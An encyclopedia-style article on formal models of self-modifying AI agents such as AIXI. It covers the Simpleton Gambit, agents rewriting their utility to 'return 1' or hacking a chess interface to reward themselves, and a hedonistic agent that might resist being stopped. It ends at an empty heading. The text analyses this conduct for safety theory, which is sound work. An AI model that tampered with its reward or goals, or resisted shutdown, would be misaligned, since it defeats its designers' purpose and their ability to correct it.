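# Minimal agent models of self-modification and observation tampering

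## The basic model of an agent and its goals

Minimal agent models of self-modification and observation tampering describe mathematically a very capable decision-maker whose program or senses can be altered, either by itself or by its world. They belong to the theory of artificial general intelligence, and most come from papers that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring wrote in 2011 and 2012. Orseau and Ring started with an idealised agent that sits safely outside its world. They then removed its protections one by one, and at each stage worked out what the agent would do if it pursued its goal perfectly. Their conclusions depend heavily on the goal, so the models need an exact way to write goals down.

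The idealised agent is a *universal agent*. It has unlimited computation, weighs every computable world it might be in, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

### Actions, observations and the prior

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the movement of a limb as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The history h is the full record of actions and observations so far, and |h| is the number of steps in it. The notation ha means the history h followed by the action a, and hao adds the resulting observation o.

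The agent does not know which environment it faces. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) treats each candidate environment as a program q that takes actions as input and outputs observations. A program is consistent with a history h if, given the actions in h, it outputs exactly the observations in h. The prior ρ assigns each program a weight, which is the agent's initial degree of belief that this program is the true environment. For a history h, ρ(h) is the combined weight of all programs consistent with h.

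The agent learns by eliminating programs whose output doesn't match what it observes. Suppose three programs remain, with weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so that ρ(h) = 1/2. If the agent takes action a, the first program would output a 1 and the other two a 0. The probability of an observation is the total weight of the programs that would output it, divided by the total weight of all remaining programs, so here a 1 and a 0 are equally likely. If the agent observes a 0, it eliminates the first program and ρ(h) falls to 1/4.

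### The three value equations

Two more functions complete the agent. The utility function u scores a history, normally between 0 and 1. The horizon function w(t, k) is the weight that an agent deciding at time t gives to utility at time k. With these, Ring and Orseau define the agent's choice in three lines:

(1) chosen action = argmaxₐ vₜ(ha), where t = |h| + 1

(2) vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

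(3) vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

In equation (1), the agent chooses the action with the highest value given the history. Equation (2) gives the value of an action. The agent does not know what observation will follow, so it calculates the value of the situation after each possible observation and averages these values by probability. Equation (3) gives the value of the situation after an observation, which is the weighted utility of this step plus the value of the best next action. Equation (2) defines that last term, so the calculation continues through every possible future, alternating between averaging over observations and choosing the best action.

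The time t is the moment of the real decision and stays fixed throughout, while |h| grows as the calculation extends further ahead. The value of w depends on how t and |h| compare.

### AIXI

The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is a reinforcement learner, so its utility is a numerical reward it receives from the environment. Its prior depends only on program length, giving an environment program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. A ten-bit program therefore has weight 1/1024, and a twenty-bit program has weight of about one millionth. The three remaining hypotheses in the example above have the weights of programs two, three and three bits long. Hutter traces this rule to Ockham's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts.

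AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under this prior (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). In any single environment, another agent may well do better.

The length of a program also depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee, and that an unlucky choice of machine can make it behave very badly.

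### Four kinds of goal

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that share the three equations and differ only in u and w.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Horizon w(t, k) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | 1 if k − t ≤ m, otherwise 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations show the goal reached, otherwise 0 | 2^(t − k) |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 if k − t ≤ m, otherwise 0 |
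| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 if k − t = m, otherwise 0 |

Here m is a constant that fixes how far ahead the agent looks. The reinforcement-learning agent simply adds up its rewards over that window.

The goal-seeking agent can collect its utility only once, so without discounting it would be indifferent between succeeding now and succeeding much later. Its horizon function halves the value of success with each step of delay. Success is worth 1 on the coming step, 1/2 on the second, and 1/8 on the fourth. The agent therefore prefers an even chance of success on the second step, worth 1/4, to certain success on the fourth, even if failure would make the goal permanently unreachable. It judges success from its observations alone.

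The prediction-seeking agent predicts the observation with the highest probability under ρ given the history. The knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite goal. Its utility rises as ρ(h) falls, which happens as it rules out more candidate environments. It counts utility at only one future moment, because ρ(h) is already a running total of what it has not ruled out.

The three surviving programs from earlier show how far apart these two goals are. Action a splits the programs, and a second action b would draw the same observation from all three. A prediction-seeking agent looking one step ahead prefers b, where it is certain to be right, to a, where it has an even chance. A knowledge-seeking agent prefers a, which will cut ρ(h) from 1/2 to 1/4 whichever observation arrives, while b would leave it at 1/2. (The utility −ρ(h) lies between −1 and 0, outside the range Ring and Orseau state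 for u. Adding 1 to it would repair this without changing any choice.)

Only the first of the four agents needs an external reward signal. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, uses the term "utility agent" for the general case, where the score can be any function of the history and no supervisor has to provide rewards. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, places the knowledge-seeking agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method that AIXI's prior is based on.

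The definitions differ slightly between papers. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* combines the three equations into one, makes the horizon function depend only on the time step, and gives the knowledge-seeking agent a score at every step, so the agent has a reason to learn quickly.

### An agent with ten steps left

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent has ten steps left and receives an average reward of 0.6 per step for honest work, meaning the task its designers intended. The window in the table runs from k = t to k = t + m, which is m + 1 steps, so m = 9.

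The value of honest work is easiest to calculate backward from the last step, where it is 0.6. One step earlier, it is 0.6 for that step plus 0.6 for the last, or 1.2. Repeating the calculation in equation (3) back to the present step gives a value of 6. No plan could earn more than 10, since no reward exceeds 1.

The agent will choose an alternative to honest work only if it is worth more than 6. If the agent could spend two steps improving its tools, earning nothing meanwhile, and then make 0.8 per step for the remaining eight, that plan would be worth 6.4 and the agent would choose it. If the improvement took three steps, the plan would be worth 5.6 and the agent would keep working. The comparison doesn't include what the designers intended, so the agent works honestly only when doing so has the highest value. Another plan could earn up to 4 more units of reward.

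### Learning agents and informed agents

The agents so far are learning agents, which start with the prior ρ and narrow it down. For each one, Ring and Orseau define an informed counterpart that knows the true environment from the start. They replace ρ with µ, a distribution that puts all its weight on the true program, but only in equation (2), which the agent uses to work out the consequences of its actions. The informed prediction-seeking agent still makes its predictions with ρ, because with µ it would predict everything correctly whatever it did, and all actions would have equal value. The informed knowledge-seeking agent also still scores itself by how many environments its observations would rule out for someone who started from ρ.

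Several of Ring and Orseau's arguments concern the informed agent, which is much easier to reason about. They then expect the learning agent to behave the same way in the long run. A small addition to the running example shows that this expectation is less justified than it looks.

Suppose the agent could also try a second job, which pays 1 per step in some of the environments it considers and 0 in the others, and that one step is enough to find out which. Let p be the agent's belief that the job pays. If it does, the agent keeps it and earns 10. If not, the agent returns to honest work for the other nine steps and earns 5.4. Trying the job is therefore worth 10p + 5.4(1 − p), which is more than the 6 from honest work alone when p is above about 0.13. At p = 0.5 the agent tries the job without any special instruction to explore. At p = 0.1 it does not, and because honest work brings no evidence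 about the second job, p stays at 0.1 and the agent never finds out, even in an environment where the job pays and an informed agent would take it at once.

Orseau proved in 2010 that this kind of thing happens to AIXI, which in some computable environments stops exploring and never reaches optimal behaviour. Leike and Hutter add that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but in general not of those it doesn't take. They also built an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior". For any computable way of behaving, this prior can give a large weight to an environment that acts normally as long as the agent behaves that way and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Nothing the agent observes while conforming can count against this environment, so the agent never becomes less confident in it. If the prescribed behaviour in the running example is honest work and this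 environment has two-thirds of the weight, the agent expects at most a third of a unit per step on average from departing, compared with 0.6 from continuing to work honestly. It therefore continues, however good the alternatives really are.

A result about an informed agent carries over to a learning agent only if the learning agent has explored enough to discover the relevant facts. Where this matters, Ring and Orseau assume that the exploration has already happened. The knowledge-seeking agent is in a better position because exploring is all it does. Orseau proved that it converges to optimal behaviour for a class of horizon functions, but only in deterministic environments. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2013, Orseau concedes that this early version of the agent may mistake noise for information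 and stare at a detuned television forever.

### What the model protects

This model assumes that the environment cannot alter the agent's program, memory or senses. The agent and environment interact only by exchanging actions and observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because the environment cannot overwrite its policy, the rule by which it acts. Such an agent is usually compared to a person playing a video game. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this player Alexei. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

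The model protects the agent's program, memory and computing power in different places. The program's safety is built into equation (3), which values a future situation by the agent's best next action. This assumes that the same rule will still be running then and will pick that action. If something had replaced the program in the meantime, the calculation would be wrong. Memory is protected in the step from h to hao, which adds one step to the record and leaves the rest unchanged. Computing power is protected because the agent evaluates the three equations instantly and without using any resources in the world.

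The model does not require the agent's observations to be accurate. An environment in which the agent can tamper with its own observations is still computable, so equations (1) to (3) apply to it unchanged. It is the designers who rely on accurate observations, because they write a utility function over observations and assume that these reflect what is happening in the environment.

Orseau points out in the interview that an agent modelled as outside its environment can still predict that a falling anvil will crush its body and cut off its rewards, provided that the body counts as part of the environment and only the brain is outside it. On this view, the traditional model is safe to use as long as one can treat the skull as unbreakable and the brain as immune to ageing, drugs, heat and magnetic fields. This is a poor approximation for software, because source code is easier to tamper with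 than a brain.

### Removing one protection at a time

Orseau and Ring gradually removed the agent's protections. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), the agent could modify its own code, and the environment could read that code but not change it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* first gave agents with fixed programs control over their own observations. It then let the environment rewrite the program as well, and added a fifth agent for that stage, the survival agent, whose utility comes only from keeping its program unchanged. The 2012 paper on memory exposed the agent's record of the past but not its program. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) went furthest by having the environment compute the agent.

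The same few agents appear throughout and share a prior and a decision rule, so if one misuses a new power and another does not, the difference must come from u or w. Changing one protection at a time makes it possible to attribute behaviour that appears only after a change to that change. However, this method can miss interactions between changes. A real machine has its code, memory and sensors exposed together, and an agent that copes with each exposure separately may not cope with all of them at once. Many of the results also fall short of theorems. Ring and Orseau call theirs "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs where they can.

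The agents used to study these questions could not be built. AIXI is incomputable, and *Embedded Agency* describes it as made of more powerful stuff than the environments it reasons about. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no finite computation can even approximate it in the limit, correcting a more hopeful remark in Hutter's overview, although a version whose expected reward falls short of the best by an arbitrarily small margin can be approximated. Ring and Orseau use such agents because only an incomputable agent is certain to find the optimal strategy. If a limited agent tampers with its own reward, the reason may be that it failed to foresee the consequences, and a more capable agent might not have done so. If an agent that makes no reasoning errors tampers, the explanation must lie in its goal and its situation.

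The argument is limited because a bounded agent may never discover a shortcut that an unbounded one finds at once. The models therefore show where perfect pursuit of a goal leads, but not how soon a real system would get there. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Orseau and Hutter, still treat AIXI as the best-understood upper limit on machine intelligence, and say it relates to working AI as thermodynamics relates to building an engine. They also point out that AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so no environment it considers can contain AIXI. This defect bears directly on self-modification. When Ring and Orseau later place the agent's program inside the world, they still need an infinitely fast machine outside the world to run it.

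## Self-modification when the environment can read the agent's code

Orseau and Ring first removed the protection around the agent's program. Their paper opens *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of the 2011 conference on the subject (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). In it, the agent can rewrite its own code, first in an environment that cannot read the code and then in one that can read it but not change it. The agent has little reason to alter its code when nothing else reads it, but an environment that reads the code can reward the agent for destroying itself.

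### The agent chooses its next program

Orseau and Ring split the agent into two parts, a program c and an executor E. The program is ordinary text, probably no longer than some tens of kilobytes, and could exist in a real machine. The executor is a fictional device outside the world that runs any program instantly, even one that needs infinite computation. At each step, E runs the current program on the history h, and the program outputs a pair ⟨a, c⟩, where a is an action in the world and c is the program E will run at the next step. If a program produces no valid output or never finishes, E substitutes a default action and keeps the program unchanged.

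The initial program c₀ is almost the same as equations (1) to (3). Equation (3) assumed that the same rule would always pick the next action, and a self-modifying agent can't assume that. It has to work out what its chosen successor would do:

(4) c₀(h) = the pair ⟨a, c⟩ with the highest vₜ(h, ⟨a, c⟩), where t = |h| + 1

(5) vₜ(h, ⟨a, c⟩) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + vₜ(h′, c(h′))], where h′ = hao

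The new term is c(h′), the pair that program c would output after the next observation. The prior, utility function and horizon function in equation (5) all belong to the current program, so the agent judges a successor by its present goal, whatever goal the successor would pursue. For example, the reinforcement-learning agent with ten steps left at 0.6 per step would earn 6 by continuing to work. If it instead works for one step while installing a program that will then do nothing and earn nothing, the plan is worth only 0.6.

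Orseau and Ring argue that this agent is optimal by its own standards. If a better program existed, the agent would foresee the better results and switch to it. It might not even need to switch, because it could calculate what the better program would do next and do the same. For example, an agent that would do best by pressing one button forever can press it at every step and keep the ability to stop. Keeping the old program is also safer, because the agent is never certain which environment it faces, and a cruder program could do badly in some of the environments it hasn't ruled out.

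The claim that the agent need not switch holds only if its later choices will agree with its present plans, and a moving window can make them disagree. Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent will live much longer but still looks ten steps ahead, and that it can accept a deal only at the next step. The deal lowers the reward at that step from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the reward nine steps later from 0.6 to 1. The present window ends one step before the gain, so the agent now counts only the loss of 0.3. At the next step, the window will include the gain, and the same program would accept the deal for a net gain of 0.1. The agent therefore does better, by its present count, to install a successor that refuses. The goal-seeking agent has no such conflict, because its discounting keeps its preferences in the same order whenever it decides.

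### What reading access changes

In the second version of the model, the environment receives the whole pair ⟨a, c⟩. The probability in equation (5) becomes ρ(o | h⟨a, c⟩), and h′ now includes the program. The rest of the equation is unchanged.

When the environment can read the agent's code, observations, including rewards, can depend on the text of the program as well as on the agent's behaviour. Two programs that would always take the same actions can therefore receive different rewards. This defeats the argument that the agent can always imitate a better program. For example, if the environment rewards only simple programs, an agent that keeps its old, complex program but behaves like a simple one receives no reward, because the reward depends on the code.

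### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring test their agents with an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. In the human version, a trusted Nobel Prize-winning scientist proposes an operation that will make you happy forever, or all-knowing, or immortal, but as intelligent as a stone. There is a small chance that it will go wrong. In the model, the agent accepts the offer by installing a simpleton, a program that outputs action 0 at every step and always names itself as its successor. AlexMennen notes in *Simpleton Gambit*, a short reference entry, that an agent that wrongly believes the offer ends up with very little because it can no longer act.

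What the world has to offer depends on the agent's goal.

| Agent | What a simpleton would receive | Informed agent | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward of 1 at every step | Accepts | Accepts if its belief in the offer is high enough |
| Goal-seeking | The goal, otherwise out of reach | Accepts | Accepts for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | Easily predictable observations | Accepts | Unclear |
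| Knowledge-seeking | Highly complex observations | Accepts | Accepts |

Let p be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the offer being real. In the running example, accepting gives a reward of 1 per step if the offer is real and 0 if it is not, while refusing leaves the agent with honest work at 0.6 per step either way. Over ten steps, the expected reward is 10p for accepting and 6 for refusing, so the agent accepts when p is above 0.6. At p = 0.7, it accepts for an expected reward of 7, with a 30% risk of spending all ten steps as a simpleton that gets no reward.

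Orseau and Ring derive a stricter condition, p > 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward for refusing a real offer. For r̄ = 0.6 this is about 0.71. To find a level of belief that guarantees acceptance, they assume the best case for refusal, in which it yields r̄ if the offer is real and the maximum of 1 in every other environment. Refusing is then worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p) per step and accepting at least p, which gives the condition. Between 0.6 and 0.71, the agent's choice depends on the reward it could get by refusing a false offer. Both thresholds approach 1 as the reward for honest work approaches the maximum, so an agent that gets high rewards from honest work is hard to tempt.

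Neither calculation explains how the agent comes to believe the offer. Orseau and Ring assume that it understands the proposal and gives it enough weight. But a real offer and a false one can produce identical observations until the agent accepts, so an agent that keeps refusing may learn nothing about which it faces. Its belief then depends on the prior and on indirect evidence, such as what happened to other programs that accepted. With AIXI's prior, the decision can depend on one bit of program length, which would be a poor reason for an agent to give up its mind. Suppose that only two environments remain, one with a real offer and one with a false offer. If their programs are equally long, p is 0.5 and the agent refuses. If the program with the real offer is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight, so p is 2/3 and the agent accepts.

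The goal-seeking agent faces an environment in which only a simpleton can reach the goal. Each time the learning agent tries another way to reach the goal and fails, it rules out environments in which that attempt would have worked. Once the environment with the offer has more than half of the remaining weight, the agent accepts. It gives up less than the reinforcement-learning agent, because after succeeding it has no further use for its intelligence. The argument covers only some goals, because for others no such environment may exist.

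A simpleton can satisfy the prediction-seeking agent even though it cannot predict anything, because in the model the prediction is part of the utility function, which computes it from ρ and the history whatever program is running. The informed agent accepts the offer at once because the observations will be easier to predict. The learning agent has less to gain. Ring and Orseau estimate that a predictor makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors in total, where q is the true environment. With logarithms to base 2, that is about twenty errors for an environment with a weight of one in a million. The learning agent must already know its environment well to recognise the offer as real, and by then it may be predicting well enough without accepting.

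The knowledge-seeking agent gets dull observations while it keeps its program. If it refuses the offer to change its program for long enough, it learns nearly everything it can learn without changing itself, and the remaining environments differ mainly in what would happen if it accepted. Suppose two environment programs remain, each with weight 1/8, and they would produce different observations only after the agent accepts. Refusing leaves ρ(h) at 1/4, and accepting cuts it to 1/8. The agent gains even if the offer is false, because it then rules out the environment in which the offer was real. The reinforcement-learning agent would gain nothing from the same false offer.

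Orseau and Ring also consider the survival agent. The environment cannot make it the offer, because the agent would have to change its program to receive the maximum utility, and any change reduces its utility to zero. They have the impression that sufficiently complex agents accept the gambit, while agents with simpler behaviour, such as the prediction-seeking and survival agents, are harder to pressure. Five agents are weak evidence for this, and Orseau and Ring do not define complexity. More likely, the offer works when the environment controls something the agent wants and cannot get otherwise. The prediction-seeking agent can get most of what it wants without help, and the survival agent wants only to keep its program unchanged, which it could not do if it accepted.

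### Is accepting a mistake?

Orseau and Ring present the gambit as a test of whether agents would modify themselves "toward their own detriment". But under equation (5), an agent that accepts a real offer makes the best choice available. The designers lose, because they wanted the work done. If the offer is false, the agent loses too, but it may still have made a reasonable bet.

The usual standard for judging learning agents is inadequate here. It counts how often the learning agent chooses worse than its informed counterpart does on the same history. A self-modifying agent can get a perfect score by becoming a simpleton at the first step. The informed agent has to follow the same history, so it becomes a simpleton too. From then on, both agents always choose the same action, so the learning agent makes no further mistakes.

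Orseau and Ring therefore suggest an informal alternative in which the informed agent keeps its program when the learning agent changes. The learning agent is then responsible for any loss the change causes. By this standard, no reinforcement-learning agent can be optimal in every environment. An agent that always refuses the offer is suboptimal wherever the offer is real, while one that ever accepts may have accepted a false offer and be unable to recover, even though the informed agent can still act. Orseau and Ring looked for a better definition but found none without problems.

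### How mortality enters the model

An agent that can choose its next program can install one that no longer pursues its utility. Ring and Orseau call such agents "mortal" and trace the idea to this first model.

After death in this sense, E continues to run the simpleton, and the environment continues to send observations and perhaps rewards. Equation (5) counts those rewards in full, because the utility function scores the history regardless of which program is running. It includes no separate penalty for death, so the reinforcement-learning agent can prefer to die when this leads to more reward than it would otherwise have received, which is 6 units in the running example. The survival agent is the exception, since its utility depends directly on the program.

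At this stage, the agent's death is also always voluntary, because the environment can offer a lot in exchange for the agent's program but cannot delete it.

### When readable code is an advantage

An environment that can read an agent's code can also reward the agent for making a promise. In 2014, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a trade game in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that can inspect one another's programs. The player programs a robot, Rob, which starts in the left of two cells with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The player's score is the total value of what robots in the left cell are carrying after five steps.

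Omega will drop its cargo if Rob has committed to dropping its own. Rob's machine is too large for Omega to simulate, so Omega reads only the first eight registers of Rob's memory. It looks for a fixed pattern of instructions that will make Rob do nothing on the next step except drop its cargo. Rob must move right, write the pattern, drop the $1, pick up the $100 and go home, which takes exactly five steps.

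A short program with these moves written into it wins. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on computing time (t) and program length (l), never wins, no matter how large those limits are or how many rounds it plays. Its choices go to the output register that controls Rob's movements, and it cannot write to the registers that contain its own code. It could drop the cargo at the right moment, but to win, it needs Omega to see the commitment in its code beforehand.

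An agent that follows equation (5) with reading access has the option that AIXItl lacks, because its output includes its next program and it can learn that Omega responds to certain texts. For this agent, the trade and the Simpleton Gambit are the same kind of choice, since the environment rewards a change of program in both. However, the commitment to Omega lasts only one step. Omega's pattern ends by running any other code Rob has stored, so Rob can restore its old program, whereas a simpleton always reinstalls itself.

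Readers disputed whether the game was a fair test. One blamed the wiring between AIXItl and the robot, arguing that bad wiring can defeat any program, for instance by making it impossible to move right. The same reader said humans would fail too, because nobody can turn their own brain into a fixed list of commands by force of will. Soares replied that human failure is no reason to stop wanting the ability. He also made the formal objection that if designers connect AIXItl's output to its program registers, the agent may no longer be AIXItl after the first step, in which case the proofs about AIXItl no longer apply to it.

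Another reader proposed running AIXItl as a virtual program whose output is a complete new program for the robot. The machine would save a backup, run the new program and reload the backup. AIXItl would treat the robot as an external device and could rewrite it at will. This could probably win the game as Soares designed it, because Omega checks only eight registers and lets Rob keep a backup in the others. The reader conceded that a stricter Omega might forbid the backup, and that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die.

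The backup scheme supports the objection about wiring, since the same AIXItl fails with one connection and could succeed with another. But wiring is not accounted for in the usual guarantee that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits whose performance one can prove. Soares is right that this guarantee does not carry over to a machine whose code other agents can inspect.

An agent given control of its program may also wreck itself by experimenting long before it discovers what Omega wants. AIXItl avoids this danger. The short winning program does too, because its author already knew the rules. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an open question how an agent would handle repeated self-improvement, even for more recent variants of AIXI that can reason about agents as powerful as themselves.

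The environment can also learn about a program without reading its code. In a second game that Soares described, Rob can cooperate or exploit, but must do a long calculation to find out how to exploit. Omega can detect the heat this produces. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1. Against an Omega that defects whenever Rob heats up, AIXItl gets only 1, because it searches through a vast number of programs at every step and cannot decide to stop. A reader suggested that Rob could run hot in every round and still mostly cooperate, so that Omega could no longer learn anything from the heat. That helps only if Omega is willing to change its rule.

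Orseau and Ring's model does not cover this second game. Their environment reads the text of c, but E runs that code outside the world and gives off no heat.

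## When an agent has reason to change its own policy or goals

Orseau and Ring argued that an agent has little reason to change its code when the environment cannot read that code. Later researchers turned this argument into theorems and found that it holds only for some ways of valuing the future. An agent keeps its goals if it foresees what its successor would do and judges the result by its present goals. If it lacks this foresight, it may change itself by accident. If it judges by whatever goals it will have later, it has a reason to change them.

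### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded this agent to adopt the goal of burning books, it would spend its future destroying what it now values. A change of goal affects every later action, so the agent has a great deal to lose by the standard of its present goal.

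The argument applies only to the agent's goal. Omohundro expects an agent to improve everything else about itself, because a faster algorithm or a better way to learn will benefit it from then on. He doubts that designers could prevent this, since an agent built to feel revulsion at editing its own source code might build a second machine to run the altered computation instead.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because the utility function is physically stored. A utility function could refer to its own stored copy, for instance by rewarding the time during which that copy has the value zero. A very large utility function might take up so much storage that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this to its rivals to make its threats credible. This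 last case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, depends on rivals being able to inspect the agent's goals, much as Omega inspected Rob's code in the trade game.

### Hibbard's proposition

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, a paper mainly about goals that do not encourage observation tampering, Hibbard (2012) proved a version of the argument. His agent chooses an action and its next policy together, as in equation (5). He showed that the agent never changes its policy if the discount rate is constant, the environment has no access to the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

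The proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to another policy were strictly better than keeping the present one. Then the other policy would have to be strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But the agent's policy, by definition, picks the best available action and successor after every observation, so no policy can do better after any of them.

The constant discount rate excludes the moving window described earlier, which can give an agent a reason to constrain its successor. The strict-improvement condition matters more than it seems to, because it means the agent leaves its program alone whenever the options tie. An agent that saw no difference between a good successor and a terrible one would therefore satisfy the proposition too.

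Hibbard also argues that an agent can improve its model of the world without changing its policy. It improves its predictions by looking back at its history, and conditioning ρ on h already does this. It can't use its present model to look ahead and discover that a different model would predict better.

### Changing the policy and changing the utility function

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) removed Hibbard's tie-breaking rule and studied agents that value the future differently. They used a constant discount factor γ between 0 and 1, with w(t, k) = γ^(k − t). Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

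In the *policy modification* model, each action is a pair ⟨a, c⟩, as in equation (4). The agent can choose only policies that have a name, such as a program. There are always more possible policies than names, because policies respond to histories, and these histories can record earlier choices of policy.

In *utility modification*, each action is a pair ⟨a, u′⟩, where u′ is the utility function the agent will have from the next step on. The agent then follows the best policy for u′. It can still make itself follow any policy by choosing a u′ that gives 1 when the latest action conforms to that policy and 0 otherwise.

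Both models assume *modification independence*, which means that the belief ρ and every utility function may depend on the agent's actions in the world and its observations, but not on which policies or utility functions it has installed.

For ρ, this means the environment cannot respond to the agent's code, which excludes the Simpleton Gambit. For u, it means the agent cannot value its code for its own sake, which excludes the survival agent. Omohundro's exceptions are also excluded, because a utility function cannot refer to its stored copy, rivals cannot react to a change of goals, and deleting part of a utility function frees no resources for use in the world.

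Designers cannot penalise self-modification under this assumption either. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in not needing such a penalty, because it would be hard to write one that exempted only useful changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents, which differ in how they value an action that includes a modification:

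(6) Hedonistic: v(h, ⟨a, u′⟩) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [u′(hao) + γ · v(hao, π)]

(7) Ignorant: v(h, ⟨a, c⟩) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [u(hao) + γ · v(hao, π)]

(8) Realistic: v(h, ⟨a, c⟩) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [u(hao) + γ · v(hao, c)]

Here π is the agent's current policy, and v(hao, π) is the value of the situation hao if π chooses every later action. The value of the same situation if the newly installed program c takes over is v(hao, c).

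The *hedonistic agent* scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, even if that function differs from its current one.

The *ignorant agent* evaluates the future with its current utility function u, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions no matter what it installs. Equation (3) makes the same assumption, so an agent designed for a world where its program cannot be changed becomes an ignorant agent in a world where it can change that program.

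The *realistic agent* also uses its present utility function, but works out what the new program would do. Equation (8) is equation (5) with a constant discount factor, so Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agent was already realistic in this sense.

### What the three agents do

Everitt and colleagues judge all three agents by one standard, the utility they can really expect to achieve according to the original utility function.

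By Theorem 14, one optimal policy for the hedonistic agent is to set its utility function to the constant 1 at every step. Every step then scores 1, the maximum, whatever the agent does in the world, so the policy's value is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. Better foresight would not help, because the theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its successor's actions. Everitt and colleagues worry most about an agent that then cares only about staying in operation to enjoy its high utility, since people might find it hard to stop. They also consider it possible that the agent would not mind being shut down, and leave open which outcome to expect.

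By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the successor they install at one step. The next observation has the same probabilities and the same utility under both policies, because of modification independence. The agent also expects the same later actions, because it believes its present policy will choose them. Every term in equation (7) is therefore the same, so the agent has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. A Mars rover of this kind might take a route that runs it into a rock and wrecks its computer, because it would expect to carry on as before.

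By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions according to the original utility function. The proof is by induction. A policy that acts optimally would not install a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing that successor would lower the expected utility below what the agent could get by keeping the original policy. The successor must therefore also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to each later one.

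This result covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, whereas Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The realistic agent may still rewrite itself, but only into programs that perform equally well in the situations it can reach, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for situations that its own choices prevent.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because equation (8) calculates exactly the quantity they judge the agent by. The theorem also shows that the quality of the agent's decisions will not decline, however many successors it has.

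### The chess agent

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits moves and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its designers want it to play well, but a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1".

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that honest play earns 0.6 per step, so it is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose also that the agent can give the command and still make a good move on that step, but plays carelessly afterwards and earns 0.1 per step.

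| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of changing it to "return 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent expects to score 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it gives the command. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whether or not it gives the command. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the present step and 0.1 for each later one, for a discounted total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. The designers would actually get 1.5 whichever of the three agents made the change.

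The realistic agent's refusal depends on the modified agent playing carelessly. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to play badly, so it might happen to play as well as before. The change would then be worth 6 to the realistic agent, which could accept or refuse it. Theorem 16 permits this because the quality of play would not drop.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent that leaves its utility function alone and alters the chess program so that it always sends a reward of 1. This is worth 10 by the agent's present utility function. Omohundro describes a similar weakness in a chess robot whose utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins. The robot can increase the number directly, and it would then stop playing chess even while protecting its utility function perfectly.

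### When designers want the goal to change

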